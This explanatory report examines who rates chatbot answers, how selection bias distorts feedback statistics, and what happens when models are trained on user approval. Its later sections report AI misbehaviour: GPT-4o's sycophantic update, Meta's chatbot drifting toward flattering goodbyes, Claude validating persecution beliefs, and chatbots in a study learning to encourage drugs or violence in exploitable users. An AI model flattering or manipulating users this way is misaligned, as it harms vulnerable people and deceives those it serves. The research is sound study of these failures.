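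When people have opted out of training, the conversations they rate can be a skewed selection. Suppose one of these users clicks the thumbs-down whenever the chatbot invents a source and rates nothing else. OpenAI may then train on all of those rated failures and none of the user's conversations that went well. Something similar can happen with Claude's business customers if they haven't otherwise allowed training.

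Anthropic makes another exception for conversations flagged for safety review, which it may use to train models that detect misuse even if the user has opted out. The training data for these models can therefore include conversations from people who opted out and tried to misuse Claude.

### Which answers people rate

Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey found weak evidence that daily users give feedback more than others, and no significant evidence of a difference by age or gender. There is better evidence about what people were doing and feeling when they rated an answer.

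The best data on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks come from an appendix to the ChatGPT study. Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to read the user's next message and label each exchange Good, Bad or Unknown by how satisfied the user sounded. To check these labels, they collected roughly 60,000 answers that users had both rated and followed with another message. Thumbs-up made up 86% of the ratings. The next message was 9.5 times as likely to be labeled Good as Bad after a thumbs-up, while the two labels were about equally likely after a thumbs-down.

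A rough comparison using these figures suggests that people rate answers more often when a conversation is going better than average. Out of 100 ratings, 86 would be thumbs up and 14 thumbs down. Leaving out the Unknown labels, the thumbs-up ratings would come with about 78 Good labels and 8 Bad ones, and the thumbs-down ratings with about 7 of each. That makes 85 Good to 15 Bad, or 5.6 to 1, and including the Unknown labels would only raise that ratio. Across all the ChatGPT conversations in the sample, the ratio was about 3 to 1 in late 2024 and a little over 4 to 1 by July 2025.

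There are two reasons for caution. The sample leaves out anyone who clicked the thumbs-down and then closed the window, as an angry user naturally might. The classifier also agreed poorly with human judges, scoring 0.14, which is only slightly better than chance. The judges' agreement score with each other was only 0.20, so satisfaction is evidently hard to infer from a typed message.

About half of the Unknown labels went to exchanges with a thumbs-down, although thumbs-down made up only 14% of ratings. Many dissatisfied users apparently click thumbs-down and then write something that doesn't sound dissatisfied. A developer who relied only on the text of conversations would miss those complaints.

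The feedback users type can lean negative even when their ratings lean positive. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a nine-week study of 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant. They rated only 0.6% of its answers, and their messages expressed negative sentiment more often than positive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found little praise in public conversations.

OpenAI's classifier labelled far more follow-up messages Good than Bad, which seems to contradict this. That is probably because it counts signs of satisfaction milder than explicit praise, but OpenAI hasn't published the classifier's instructions, so outsiders can't check. If the pattern in the clicks holds, a developer who trains on thumbs ratings gets mostly approval, while one who collects corrections from conversations gets mostly complaints, even from the same users.

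Satisfaction also depends on what people use the chatbot for. The classifier counted more than seven Good exchanges for each Bad one in conversations for self-expression, which include chitchat, personal reflection and role play. The ratio was 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for creating or analysing images and other media. The classifier also found that people seeking information or advice were more satisfied than people who wanted the chatbot to produce something, and users' own ratings agreed on this point.

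These are differences in satisfaction, and Chatterji and colleagues don't report how often users rate answers on each topic. But the ratios imply that if only dissatisfied people rated answers, an exchange about images would be about three times as likely to produce a rating as one about self-expression (37% of exchanges against 12.5%). If only satisfied people rated answers, the exchange about self-expression would be 1.4 times as likely to produce a rating as the one about images. A developer who collected mainly complaints would therefore get a more distorted picture of what people use the product for than one who collected mainly praise.

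The topics people ask about can also introduce a demographic skew. Users with typically masculine names were more likely to ask for technical help or images, the two topics with the least satisfied users, while those with typically feminine names were more likely to ask for writing or practical guidance. Men might therefore give more than their share of thumbs-down ratings, even if men and women were equally likely to rate a response that annoyed them.

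*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) concludes that people mostly give feedback after strongly good or bad experiences. It examines ratings of an assistant that guides people through recipes and DIY jobs. The ratings used a five-point scale, which can show whether people with moderate opinions stay silent, unlike thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which have no middle option. The average was 3.44, but the ratings clustered around 1 and 5. Users who never started a task gave 3.05 on average, those who started one gave 3.84, and those who finished gave 4.17.

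That is plausible, but the clustering alone doesn't prove it. An assistant that either gets someone through a recipe or fails at the first step might get mostly ones and fives even if everybody rated it. Three outside judges read transcripts and tried to rate them as the user would. Their average was 2.7, lower than the users' own. The users had already rated those conversations, so selection can't explain the gap, which comes from the difference between using the assistant and reading the transcript afterwards.

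Research on online reviews offers a way to tell whether extreme ratings reflect extreme opinions or the silence of people with moderate ones. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2009), in *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, noted that Amazon's ratings tend to form a J, with many fives, some ones and few in between. When they asked everyone in an experiment to rate a product, the J disappeared and most ratings fell in the middle. They attributed the J to two kinds of selection: people tend to buy products they expect to like, and buyers with moderate opinions seldom write reviews. Chatbot feedback similarly leaves out people who don't sign up because they distrust chatbots, as well as contented users who never rate a response.

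In *The Polarity of Online Reviews* (2020), Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that ratings on most platforms clustered at the extremes. This pattern was weaker where people reviewed more often, presumably because someone who reviews every restaurant will review some mediocre ones. If chatbot users behave the same way, frequent raters give the less extreme ratings, and a developer who limits their influence to keep a few people from dominating the feedback might end up with more extreme feedback.

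Product reviews are an imperfect guide to chatbot feedback. A reviewer has usually paid for the product and writes about it once, for other shoppers, while a chatbot user may rate the same product dozens of times.

### What developers have not published

No developer appears to have published the age, gender, nationality or politics of the people who click its feedback buttons. Evidence about users in general can't fill this gap, because the people who click may be a very unusual 1% of them.

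OpenAI could publish some of this without much new work. Chatterji and colleagues had thumbs ratings, and elsewhere in the same study they used names, ages and countries. They also matched about 130,000 users' ChatGPT activity with their education and occupation through an outside vendor, whose system released figures only for groups of at least 100 people. OpenAI could follow the same rules to publish a table showing which users give thumbs ratings, by age or occupation.

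The people who train models at Anthropic may know less about the raters, because they get feedback without user IDs. They can't easily tell whether a hundred ratings came from one person or a hundred people unless someone counts ratings per account beforehand.

Users' politics and intentions are harder to measure because ordinary account records don't include them. A developer could survey a random sample of users who had just given feedback, asking why they gave it and a few political questions, and then compare their political answers with those of users who hadn't given feedback. But this survey would also be voluntary, and anyone who had given feedback in order to corrupt the model would have little reason to answer honestly.

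## How selection distorts ratings, and how far statistics can correct it

A developer that knows nothing about its raters can still calculate how much a difference in response rates would skew the ratings. It needs only the size of a group and how often its members respond compared with everyone else.

### A group's share of the ratings

The earlier formula for a group's share of the feedback used the average response rate. It can also be written with separate rates for the group, which makes up a share *p* of users and rates a share *r*₁ of its answers, and for everyone else, who rate a share *r*₂. If everyone uses the chatbot equally, the group's share of the ratings is

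*p* · *r*₁ / (*p* · *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *r*₂).

Imagine that 1% of users are hostile and rate half of the answers they get. Out of a million answers, 10,000 go to hostile users, who rate 5,000 of them. The other 990,000 go to everyone else. If other users rate 0.5% of theirs, they supply 4,950 ratings, and the hostile 1% supply about half of the total. Their share falls quickly if other users respond more often:

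| Response rate of other users | Hostile users' share of all ratings |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 9% |

All of these inputs are invented. The hostile users do the same thing in each row, and their influence changes only because other users are more or less active.

The result depends on the ratio of the two response rates, not their level. If hostile users were 1% of all users and rated only 5% of the answers they received, they would still supply about half of the ratings if everyone else rated 0.05%. A group of 1% has to respond 99 times as often as other users to supply half of the ratings, and a group of 10% has to respond 9 times as often. Contributions to forums are so concentrated that habitual raters may well respond 99 times as often as everyone else, but they aren't necessarily hostile.

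The same arithmetic applies to opinions. Suppose users are satisfied with 80% of answers, but rate only 0.5% of the answers that satisfy them and 3% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 answers, the developer gets 400 thumbs-up and 600 thumbs-down, so only 40% of the ratings are positive. If the two response rates are swapped, it gets 2,400 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, or 96% positive. The ChatGPT data described earlier suggest that people rate more when things go well, while Morandi and Viswanathan assume that they rate more when things go badly. A developer therefore can't assume it knows whether its ratings overstate or understate satisfaction.

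Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) reports that a week after launching AI answers in its Bing search engine, Microsoft announced that 71% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The true share of satisfied users would be 94% if dissatisfied users were six times as likely as satisfied users to rate an answer, and 29% if the reverse were true.

### Why a million ratings may be worth forty

Collecting more ratings reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't change who responds. In the example above, a developer with a hundred times as many users would get the same 40%, with more decimal places. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error:

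average among those who respond − average among everyone = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population that responds, σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, and ρ is the correlation between responding and opinion. For yes-or-no opinions, σ is at most 0.5.

To derive the formula, let *R* be 1 for each rated answer and 0 for the rest, and let *G* be 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 if not. The average of *G* among rated answers equals the average of *R* × *G* divided by the average of *R*. Subtracting the overall average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that by *f* gives the square root in the formula. Since this is only algebra, the formula holds for any set of ratings, provided people rate honestly.

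In the example with 80% satisfied users, *f* is 1%, σ is 0.4 and ρ is about −0.10. Multiplying the three terms gives −0.10 × 9.95 × 0.4, or about −40 percentage points, which is the gap between 80% and 40%.

When researchers choose people at random and everyone answers, ρ is tiny, and it gets smaller as the population grows. Nothing keeps it small when people choose for themselves whether to respond. Meng uses this to calculate how large a random sample would have the same typical error as a self-selected one. The answer is roughly

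*f* / (1 − *f*) × 1/ρ².

If users rate 0.1% of a billion answers, and the correlation between whether an answer is rated and whether the user is satisfied with it is 0.005, a developer could have a million ratings and know as little about average satisfaction as if it had asked 40 people at random. The usual margin of error for a million responses is 0.1 percentage points, but if opinion is evenly split, the actual error here would be about 8 points. Meng warns that larger datasets make people more confident in such mistaken estimates.

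The figure of 0.005 comes from Meng's analysis of a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, which found about that much correlation between responding and not supporting Trump. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as 400 random ones. No developer seems to have published the correlation for a chatbot, but a modest difference in how often users rate answers would be enough to produce one of 0.005. If half of all users are satisfied and the overall response rate is 0.1%, satisfied users would have to rate 0.116% of their answers and dissatisfied users 0.084%. Those rates differ by less than 40%. In the earlier example they differed sixfold, and any number of ratings would be only as accurate as a single random one.

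Persuading everyone to rate twice as often wouldn't help either, because it would double both *r*₁ and *r*₂ and leave each group's share unchanged. The error shrinks only if the extra ratings come mainly from under-represented people, or if nearly everyone responds. If half of the population answered, a correlation of 0.05 would still make their answers worth no more than 400 random ones, however large the population.

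### The vaccine surveys

Researchers can rarely check a large survey against the truth. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, had a chance to do so because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. They compared the official count with three surveys:

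| Survey | Responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

In April, a week of responses to the Facebook survey was less informative than ten random responses. One reason was that people without a college degree were badly under-represented, and the weights did not adjust for education or race. The Census Bureau's weights adjusted for both, but its survey estimate was still more than ten percentage points too high in late May.

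Bradley and colleagues also recalculated one of the Axios-Ipsos rounds from March using only the Facebook survey's weighting variables, age and gender. The result was 2 points too high, while Facebook's estimate for the same period was 11 points too high. Most of the difference between the surveys therefore came from who answered them. Ipsos recruits its panel by post and lends tablets to people without internet access.

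Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it overestimated vaccination, but argue that they designed it to detect trends and compare places. A bias that stays the same cancels out of such comparisons. By early May, the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate much as the official figures did, with a rank correlation of 0.8, where 1 means the same order. They calculated that a random sample would need 15,000 to 20,000 people to match the survey's ranking that summer, even though the survey was nearly worthless for estimating the vaccination rate itself.

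Both sides have a point. Bradley and colleagues also found that the Facebook survey ranked the states well in May. But its error had grown from a few percentage points in January to 17, so anyone relying on it would have thought the vaccination campaign was moving faster than it was.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) also found that selection distorted comparisons less than overall rates. In India, 25,000 weekly responses to the same Facebook survey estimated the overall vaccination rate about as accurately as two random responses would. Estimates of changes over time were less distorted, as were estimates of the gap between men and women in the American data.

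If the bias in ratings is steady, a developer can still pick the better of two chatbot versions, but the bias can distort the size of the difference. Suppose dissatisfied users are always six times as likely to rate, and a new version raises true satisfaction from 80% to 85%. The share of positive ratings rises from 40% to 49%, which makes the improvement look nearly twice as large as it is. Now suppose satisfaction stays at 80%, but a friendlier thumbs-up button in the new version doubles the response rate of satisfied users. The share of positive ratings rises from 40% to 57%, which looks to the developer like a big improvement.

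### Weighting the ratings

Survey researchers try to correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. The same methods work on chatbot ratings when raters differ from other users only in ways the developer can see, such as the topic of the conversation.

Consider an invented chatbot that people use for two things, with at most one rating per conversation:

| | Writing help | Programming |
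|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Satisfied users | 90% | 50% |
| Conversations with a rating | 1% | 8% |
| Thumbs-up | 720 | 800 |
| Thumbs-down | 80 | 800 |

The developer can see every row except the second. True satisfaction across all conversations is 82%, but only 63% of the ratings (1,520 of 2,400) are positive, because two-thirds of the ratings come from programmers.

Post-stratification corrects this in three steps:

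1. Sort all the conversations by topic, including those without a rating.
2. Calculate the share of positive ratings within each topic, which is 90% for writing help and 50% for programming.
3. Multiply each share by the topic's share of all conversations and add the results: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

Inverse-probability weighting gives each rating a weight of one divided by the chance that a conversation of its kind is rated. A rating for writing help counts as 1/0.01, or 100 conversations, and a rating for programming as 1/0.08, or 12.5. The 720 thumbs-up for writing help and 800 for programming then represent 720 × 100 + 800 × 12.5 = 82,000 of the 100,000 conversations, again 82%.

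The two methods agree here because both use the same two topics. Inverse-probability weighting also lets a developer estimate each conversation's chance of being rated from features such as its topic, length and language. When that chance is small, a small error in estimating it produces a very large error in the weight. If a topic with 20,000 conversations had only two ratings, each would stand for 10,000 conversations, and one person changing their rating would move the overall result by ten points.

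Even sound weights reduce precision. By the standard formula for weighted samples, the 2,400 ratings in the example give an estimate only as precise as one from about 1,200 equally weighted ratings. Weighting also can't represent people who supply no ratings.

Both methods assume that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. Suppose dissatisfied users are four times as likely to rate. For writing help, 4% of dissatisfied users and 1% of satisfied users rate; for programming, 16% and 4% do. The developer gets 720 thumbs-up and 320 thumbs-down for writing help, and 400 thumbs-up and 1,600 thumbs-down for programming. The raw share of positive ratings is 37%. Weighting by topic raises it to 59%, but the true share is still 82%.

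The developer can't discover this from the ratings. If 90% of the people who wanted writing help were satisfied, response rates of 1% among the satisfied and 4% among the dissatisfied would produce 720 thumbs-up and 320 thumbs-down. If only 50% were satisfied, rates of 1.8% and 0.8% would produce the same counts. As Morandi and Viswanathan put it, there are two equations and three unknowns: the share of satisfied users and the response rates of the satisfied and the dissatisfied.

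A developer that somehow knew the ratio was four to one could divide the thumbs-down by four before weighting, and would get 82%. If the two groups were equally likely to respond, as in the table, the same correction would introduce a bias and give 94%.

### How well a rough guess works

Morandi and Viswanathan tested whether a rough guess about response rates would be enough for a developer. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored four model answers to each question. They took 5,000 questions and counted an answer as satisfactory if it scored at least 7 out of 10, which 62.5% did. They sorted the questions into 18 topics by computer, hid the scores, and simulated users who rated some of the answers.

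The simulated response rates varied by topic. Within each topic, dissatisfied users could also be more likely to respond than satisfied ones, up to a maximum ratio that the researchers changed from one test to the next. The table gives the error in percentage points for the raw average, for inverse-probability weighting by topic, and for a statistical model that also uses a guess about response rates:

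| Maximum ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response | Raw average | Weighted by topic | With guessed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, the raw average was off by 25 to 43 points over this range and the corrected estimate by 4 to 13. The detailed results match the figures for the corrected estimate, but they show a raw error that starts at 2.5 points, not 25. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the correction made the estimate much worse, for the same reason that dividing the thumbs-down by four did.

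The guess is that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate. Both numbers are loose starting points, which the model adjusts for each topic. Versions of the model without this outside knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points when the maximum ratio was 10, so a more elaborate model did not make up for a lack of knowledge about how people respond.

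The guess was also good for the simulated users, whose basic response rates averaged 7%. A real developer would have to find its own. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest working it out from the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but that requires assuming how many users are satisfied, which is what the developer wants to find out. When a product gets two thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, dissatisfied users are twice as likely as satisfied ones to rate if half of all users are satisfied, and 18 times as likely if 90% are. Morandi and Viswanathan consider a range of 30% to 70% satisfied wide enough for any commercial product, but this is hard to reconcile with the satisfaction that OpenAI's classifier found in ChatGPT conversations.

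The corrected estimates also came with wide ranges. In 50 repeated simulations, the model's 95% range always included the true figure, but it was typically 40 percentage points wide. In the main test it ran from 38% to 72%, so a developer couldn't have told whether most users were satisfied. The simulated users were easier to study than real ones because they rated at least 7% of answers, they never lied, and the researchers left out the 49% of answers whose questions didn't fit a topic.

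Morandi and Viswanathan say that in one real product the ratings implied a quality of 34% when the true quality was 83%. This is their most striking figure, but it doesn't come from their experiment. They cite a technical disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), so there is no independent confirmation. They also call the 83% "recovered", which suggests that it was estimated rather than measured. If it came from the disclosure's core method, there is reason to doubt it, because Morandi and Viswanathan test that method in their newer paper and find it 26 points off.

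A better source for the guess would be a past case where the true result became known. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, tried this on a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The survey again had too few Trump voters, even though respondents were matched to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. Correcting each state's figure with the average correlation from 2016 cut the typical error in Trump's share of the vote from 13 points to 5. Chooi made this correction after the election, knowing that the bias had persisted, and warns that it may not persist next time. A chatbot developer also has no equivalent of an election result to learn from unless it measures the true figure itself.

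### Asking a random sample

Without making assumptions about the users who don't respond, a developer can conclude almost nothing about all users from those who do. If 1% of users respond and 40% of those are satisfied, the share of all users who are satisfied could be anything from 0.4% to 99.4%. Chooi cites a similar calculation by the economists Dominitz and Manski. They found that a poll's reported error of about 3% grew to about 49% when they allowed for any possible opinions among the people who hadn't answered.

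The remedy that needs the fewest assumptions is to ask randomly chosen users for a rating and then follow up with those who don't reply. In another invented example, a developer picks 2,000 users, of whom 80% are satisfied. Half of the satisfied users and 70% of the dissatisfied ones respond, which gives 800 positive and 280 negative ratings, or 74% positive. That is already much closer to the actual 80% than the 40% from the thumbs buttons in the earlier example.

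The developer then picks 200 of the 920 people who didn't reply, again at random, and follows up with reminders and a small payment. Suppose 160 of them now answer and 139 are satisfied. If those 160 are representative of all 920, about 799 of the 920 are satisfied. Adding the 800 satisfied people who replied the first time gives 1,599 out of 2,000, or 80%. Depending on how many of the 40 who never answered are satisfied, the result could be anywhere from 72% to 81%, before allowing for chance.

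Random selection also limits the influence of a determined minority. Hostile users who make up 1% of the population will make up about 1% of those invited, however eager they are to respond. If all of them answer and only half of the other users do, they supply about 2% of the ratings. If the ratings came from the thumbs buttons instead, the same users could supply half of them.

Following up with people who don't respond is essential, because even people invited at random choose whether to answer. The Facebook vaccine survey invited a random selection of Facebook's users, who then made that choice. The Census Bureau invited about a million people at random and got roughly 75,000 responses, while about half of those Axios-Ipsos invited took part. Yang and colleagues found that a telephone survey in India, which used random sampling and reached about 2,700 people a week, was only as accurate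 as nine perfectly random responses would have been. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys against vaccination records and found a median error of 9.8 points. If a chatbot showed a pop-up to random users and 99% of them closed it, the results would have much the same problem as the thumbs buttons.

A developer can test whether willingness to respond is connected to opinion by randomly varying how hard it tries to get responses. It might send half of the sample a plain request and offer the other half $10. If the paid group responds more and gives different ratings, willingness and opinion are connected, unless the money itself changed what people said. Chooi mentions work by the political scientist Michael Bailey that uses randomisation in this way to estimate the correlation in Meng's formula.

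Surveying a small random sample of users can also make the larger set of volunteers' ratings more useful. If 80% of the sample is satisfied but only 40% of the thumbs ratings are positive, dissatisfied users must be six times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The developer can apply that ratio to next month's thumbs ratings. If the positive share rises from 40% to 49%, satisfaction has risen from 80% to about 85%. The developer would have to repeat the survey from time to time, and certainly after changing the buttons.

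Two thousand ratings are enough to measure average satisfaction, but far too few to replace the 100,000 hearts that Meta used to train its reward model. They are also too few to measure the views of small groups. If one user in a thousand writes in Lao, the sample will contain about two Lao speakers. To learn what they think, the developer would have to deliberately invite many more of them and then give each of their ratings less weight in the overall average.

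## What happens when a model is trained on what users reward

Unrepresentative ratings give a developer an inaccurate measure of user satisfaction. If the developer also trains a model on those ratings, they change the answers everyone gets, including people who never rate anything. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the clearest public evidence of how large that change can be.

### Training on hearts at Meta

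Han and colleagues first checked which kind of feedback best predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. Hearts had the strongest positive association, followed by thumbs-up, while users who gave a thumbs-down were more likely to leave. People who already like the chatbot may both send hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that answers that earn hearts make users stay.

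Users tended to send hearts when they were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. They often sent one to end a chat warmly. The reward model learned these habits well, scoring a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave proper refusals low scores because people rarely send a heart after a refusal.

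The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned each user to one of them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
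| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Since nothing else differed, the experiment shows that a signal from about one message in a thousand changed the model for everyone, including users who never sent a heart. The model's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. At the higher weight, Meta gained about 280 hearts per million messages.

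The 28% increase is well supported, but the 9.7% increase is less certain than it looks. Han and colleagues calculated the margin of error as if every message were independent, but one user may send many hearts. If that made the variance just a fifth larger than they assumed, the 9.7% increase could be due to chance. The variance would have to be about nine times larger before the same was true of the 28% increase.

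Han and colleagues say in their introduction that training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety, but their detailed results show losses in both. They report that the helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that scores 0.25 higher than another, the average gap between the first and third versions, should win about 56% of the time, so the loss is moderate. The share of unsafe answers rose by a little over one percentage point at the lower weight and no further at the higher one.

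The best-known side effect was that the chatbot began to say "bye" more often, because messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data. In one conversation with the most heavily trained version, a user typed gibberish several times and got an affectionate farewell each time. The extra goodbyes can't explain much of the increase in hearts, though. If they earned hearts at the old rate, they would have added only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone.

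The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. People were already sending hearts in much the same kinds of conversation, so the training mainly pleased those who used the chatbot for company. Han and colleagues don't report the change in tone separately for factual questions, so it's unclear how much more cheerful the chatbot became when giving tax advice, for example.

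The experiment also shows that a small weight doesn't guarantee a small effect. Goodbyes nearly tripled at a weight of 0.1, when the other two reward models had a combined weight of 1. To see why, suppose a developer scores each answer as

0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + 0.1 × predicted hearts.

If two answers are equally helpful and safe, but one ends with "sending love!", the heart reactions determine which one gets the higher reward, and would do so even if their weight were 0.01. A weak signal from a few users can therefore have a large influence on anything the other signals don't measure, such as tone.

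Predicted hearts may have been even less constrained in Meta's set-up than in this formula, because Han and colleagues paired each reward model with its own set of prompts. They suggest that a better method would count predicted hearts only when the helpfulness model also scores the answer highly. The model would then be rewarded for saying goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

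The experiment can't show whether the people who send hearts pushed the model toward behavior that other users didn't want. Testing that would require a fourth version of the model, trained on the reactions of a representative group.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

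OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, on 2 May, it said that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. They included changes to ChatGPT's memory and to how recent its data was, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

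This account is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs ratings. It is therefore weaker evidence that feedback changed the model than Meta's experiment is. The case matters more for its scale, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's automated tests before the release had good results, but none of them measured sycophancy, and the company had not asked its expert testers to look for it. Some testers were worried about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong call.

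The company promised to block future releases if there are problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give long-term satisfaction more weight in training, and let users choose between personalities because, it said, one default can't suit everybody.

OpenAI also proposed an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users could try some models before launch and give direct feedback. These volunteers could help OpenAI find faults, but their feedback wouldn't show what most users want.

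People who chose to speak up also helped expose the flattery. OpenAI monitored user feedback among other signals that weekend and afterwards thanked everyone who had complained. Those people may have been no more typical than the ones who click thumbs-up, but they could object to the chatbot's personality as a whole instead of rating a single answer, which can be quite pleasant even when it is flattering.

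### Who rates and what people reward

The GPT-4o case shows that users' approval can mislead a developer, but not that the wrong users were rating. Most ChatGPT users might still have rewarded flattery if all of them had rated every answer.

OpenAI's A/B tests track usage as well as ratings, and usage covers everyone in the test group, including people who never rate. If those people had also used the new version more, that would suggest that they liked it too. But OpenAI didn't say which of its measures were favourable.

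The two errors can be separated with simple arithmetic:

approval among raters − benefit to users = (approval among raters − approval among all users) + (approval among all users − benefit to users).

The first bracket is the error from who rates, and the second is the error from what people reward. In an invented example, a developer compares a flattering chatbot with a candid one. Of the people who rate, 70% prefer the flattering one. If everybody rated, 60% would, but it serves only 40% of users better. The ratings are therefore 30 points too high, with 10 points coming from who rates and 20 from what people reward. Perfect weighting, or a random sample in which everyone answers, would remove the 10 points and leave the 20. The developer would still release the flattering chatbot because a representative majority would prefer it.

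The second error is harder to measure because benefit has to be judged by something other than approval at the time. A developer could ask the same people a month later whether the advice worked, or have experts check the answers for mistakes.

Meta's goodbye example doesn't fit neatly into either category. People tended to send hearts at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot happened to be saying goodbye, rather than because they wanted more farewells. Even if every user had sent hearts at the same rate and in the same way, the reward model would still have learned to favour goodbyes. Choosing which users to ask wouldn't fix this, but asking them to rate randomly chosen answers might.

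A different team at Meta found the same problem with thumbs-up ratings. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict users' reactions and concluded that they were unsuitable for direct use in training, for four reasons:

- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy.
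- Users often don't rate an early question that clarifies what they want, but do rate the final answer. The model therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can score well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the quality of the answer.
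- The reward models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the last answer.

None of these four problems depends on raters being unusual people. They would remain if all users were equally likely to click.

There is also evidence that people approve of answers that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users, including one who said "it wasn't me", later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

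Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. Users chose whether to submit ratings, so selection may account for part of the difference. But when Sharma and colleagues used artificial prompts to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it also sometimes gave a higher score to the riskier answer. They caution that people may want to defer to a chatbot, in which case their approval would be sincere and not obviously mistaken.

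Their data also show how the two errors get mixed up. The share of risky conversations in the submitted feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Claude or its users may have changed over that time, but so may the group of people who submit feedback, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### When only a few users can be exploited

In the cases described so far, a few people's preferences changed a model for everyone. Training can also go wrong for only a few people, without changing anyone else's answers.

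Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the user talks to a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drugs, violence or theft. The researchers made some of these users exploitable, meaning that they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the rest gave good ratings for sound advice. The text introducing each user also contained hints about their character, for example that they were gullible or made their own decisions.

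In each round of training, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers collected the especially good and bad ratings and adjusted the chatbot to produce more of what had earned the good ones. After several rounds, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in exploitable users and gave appropriate advice to the others, even when only 2% of users were exploitable. This also happened when the text didn't describe those users as gullible, so other differences in how the two groups appeared were enough for the chatbot to treat them differently.

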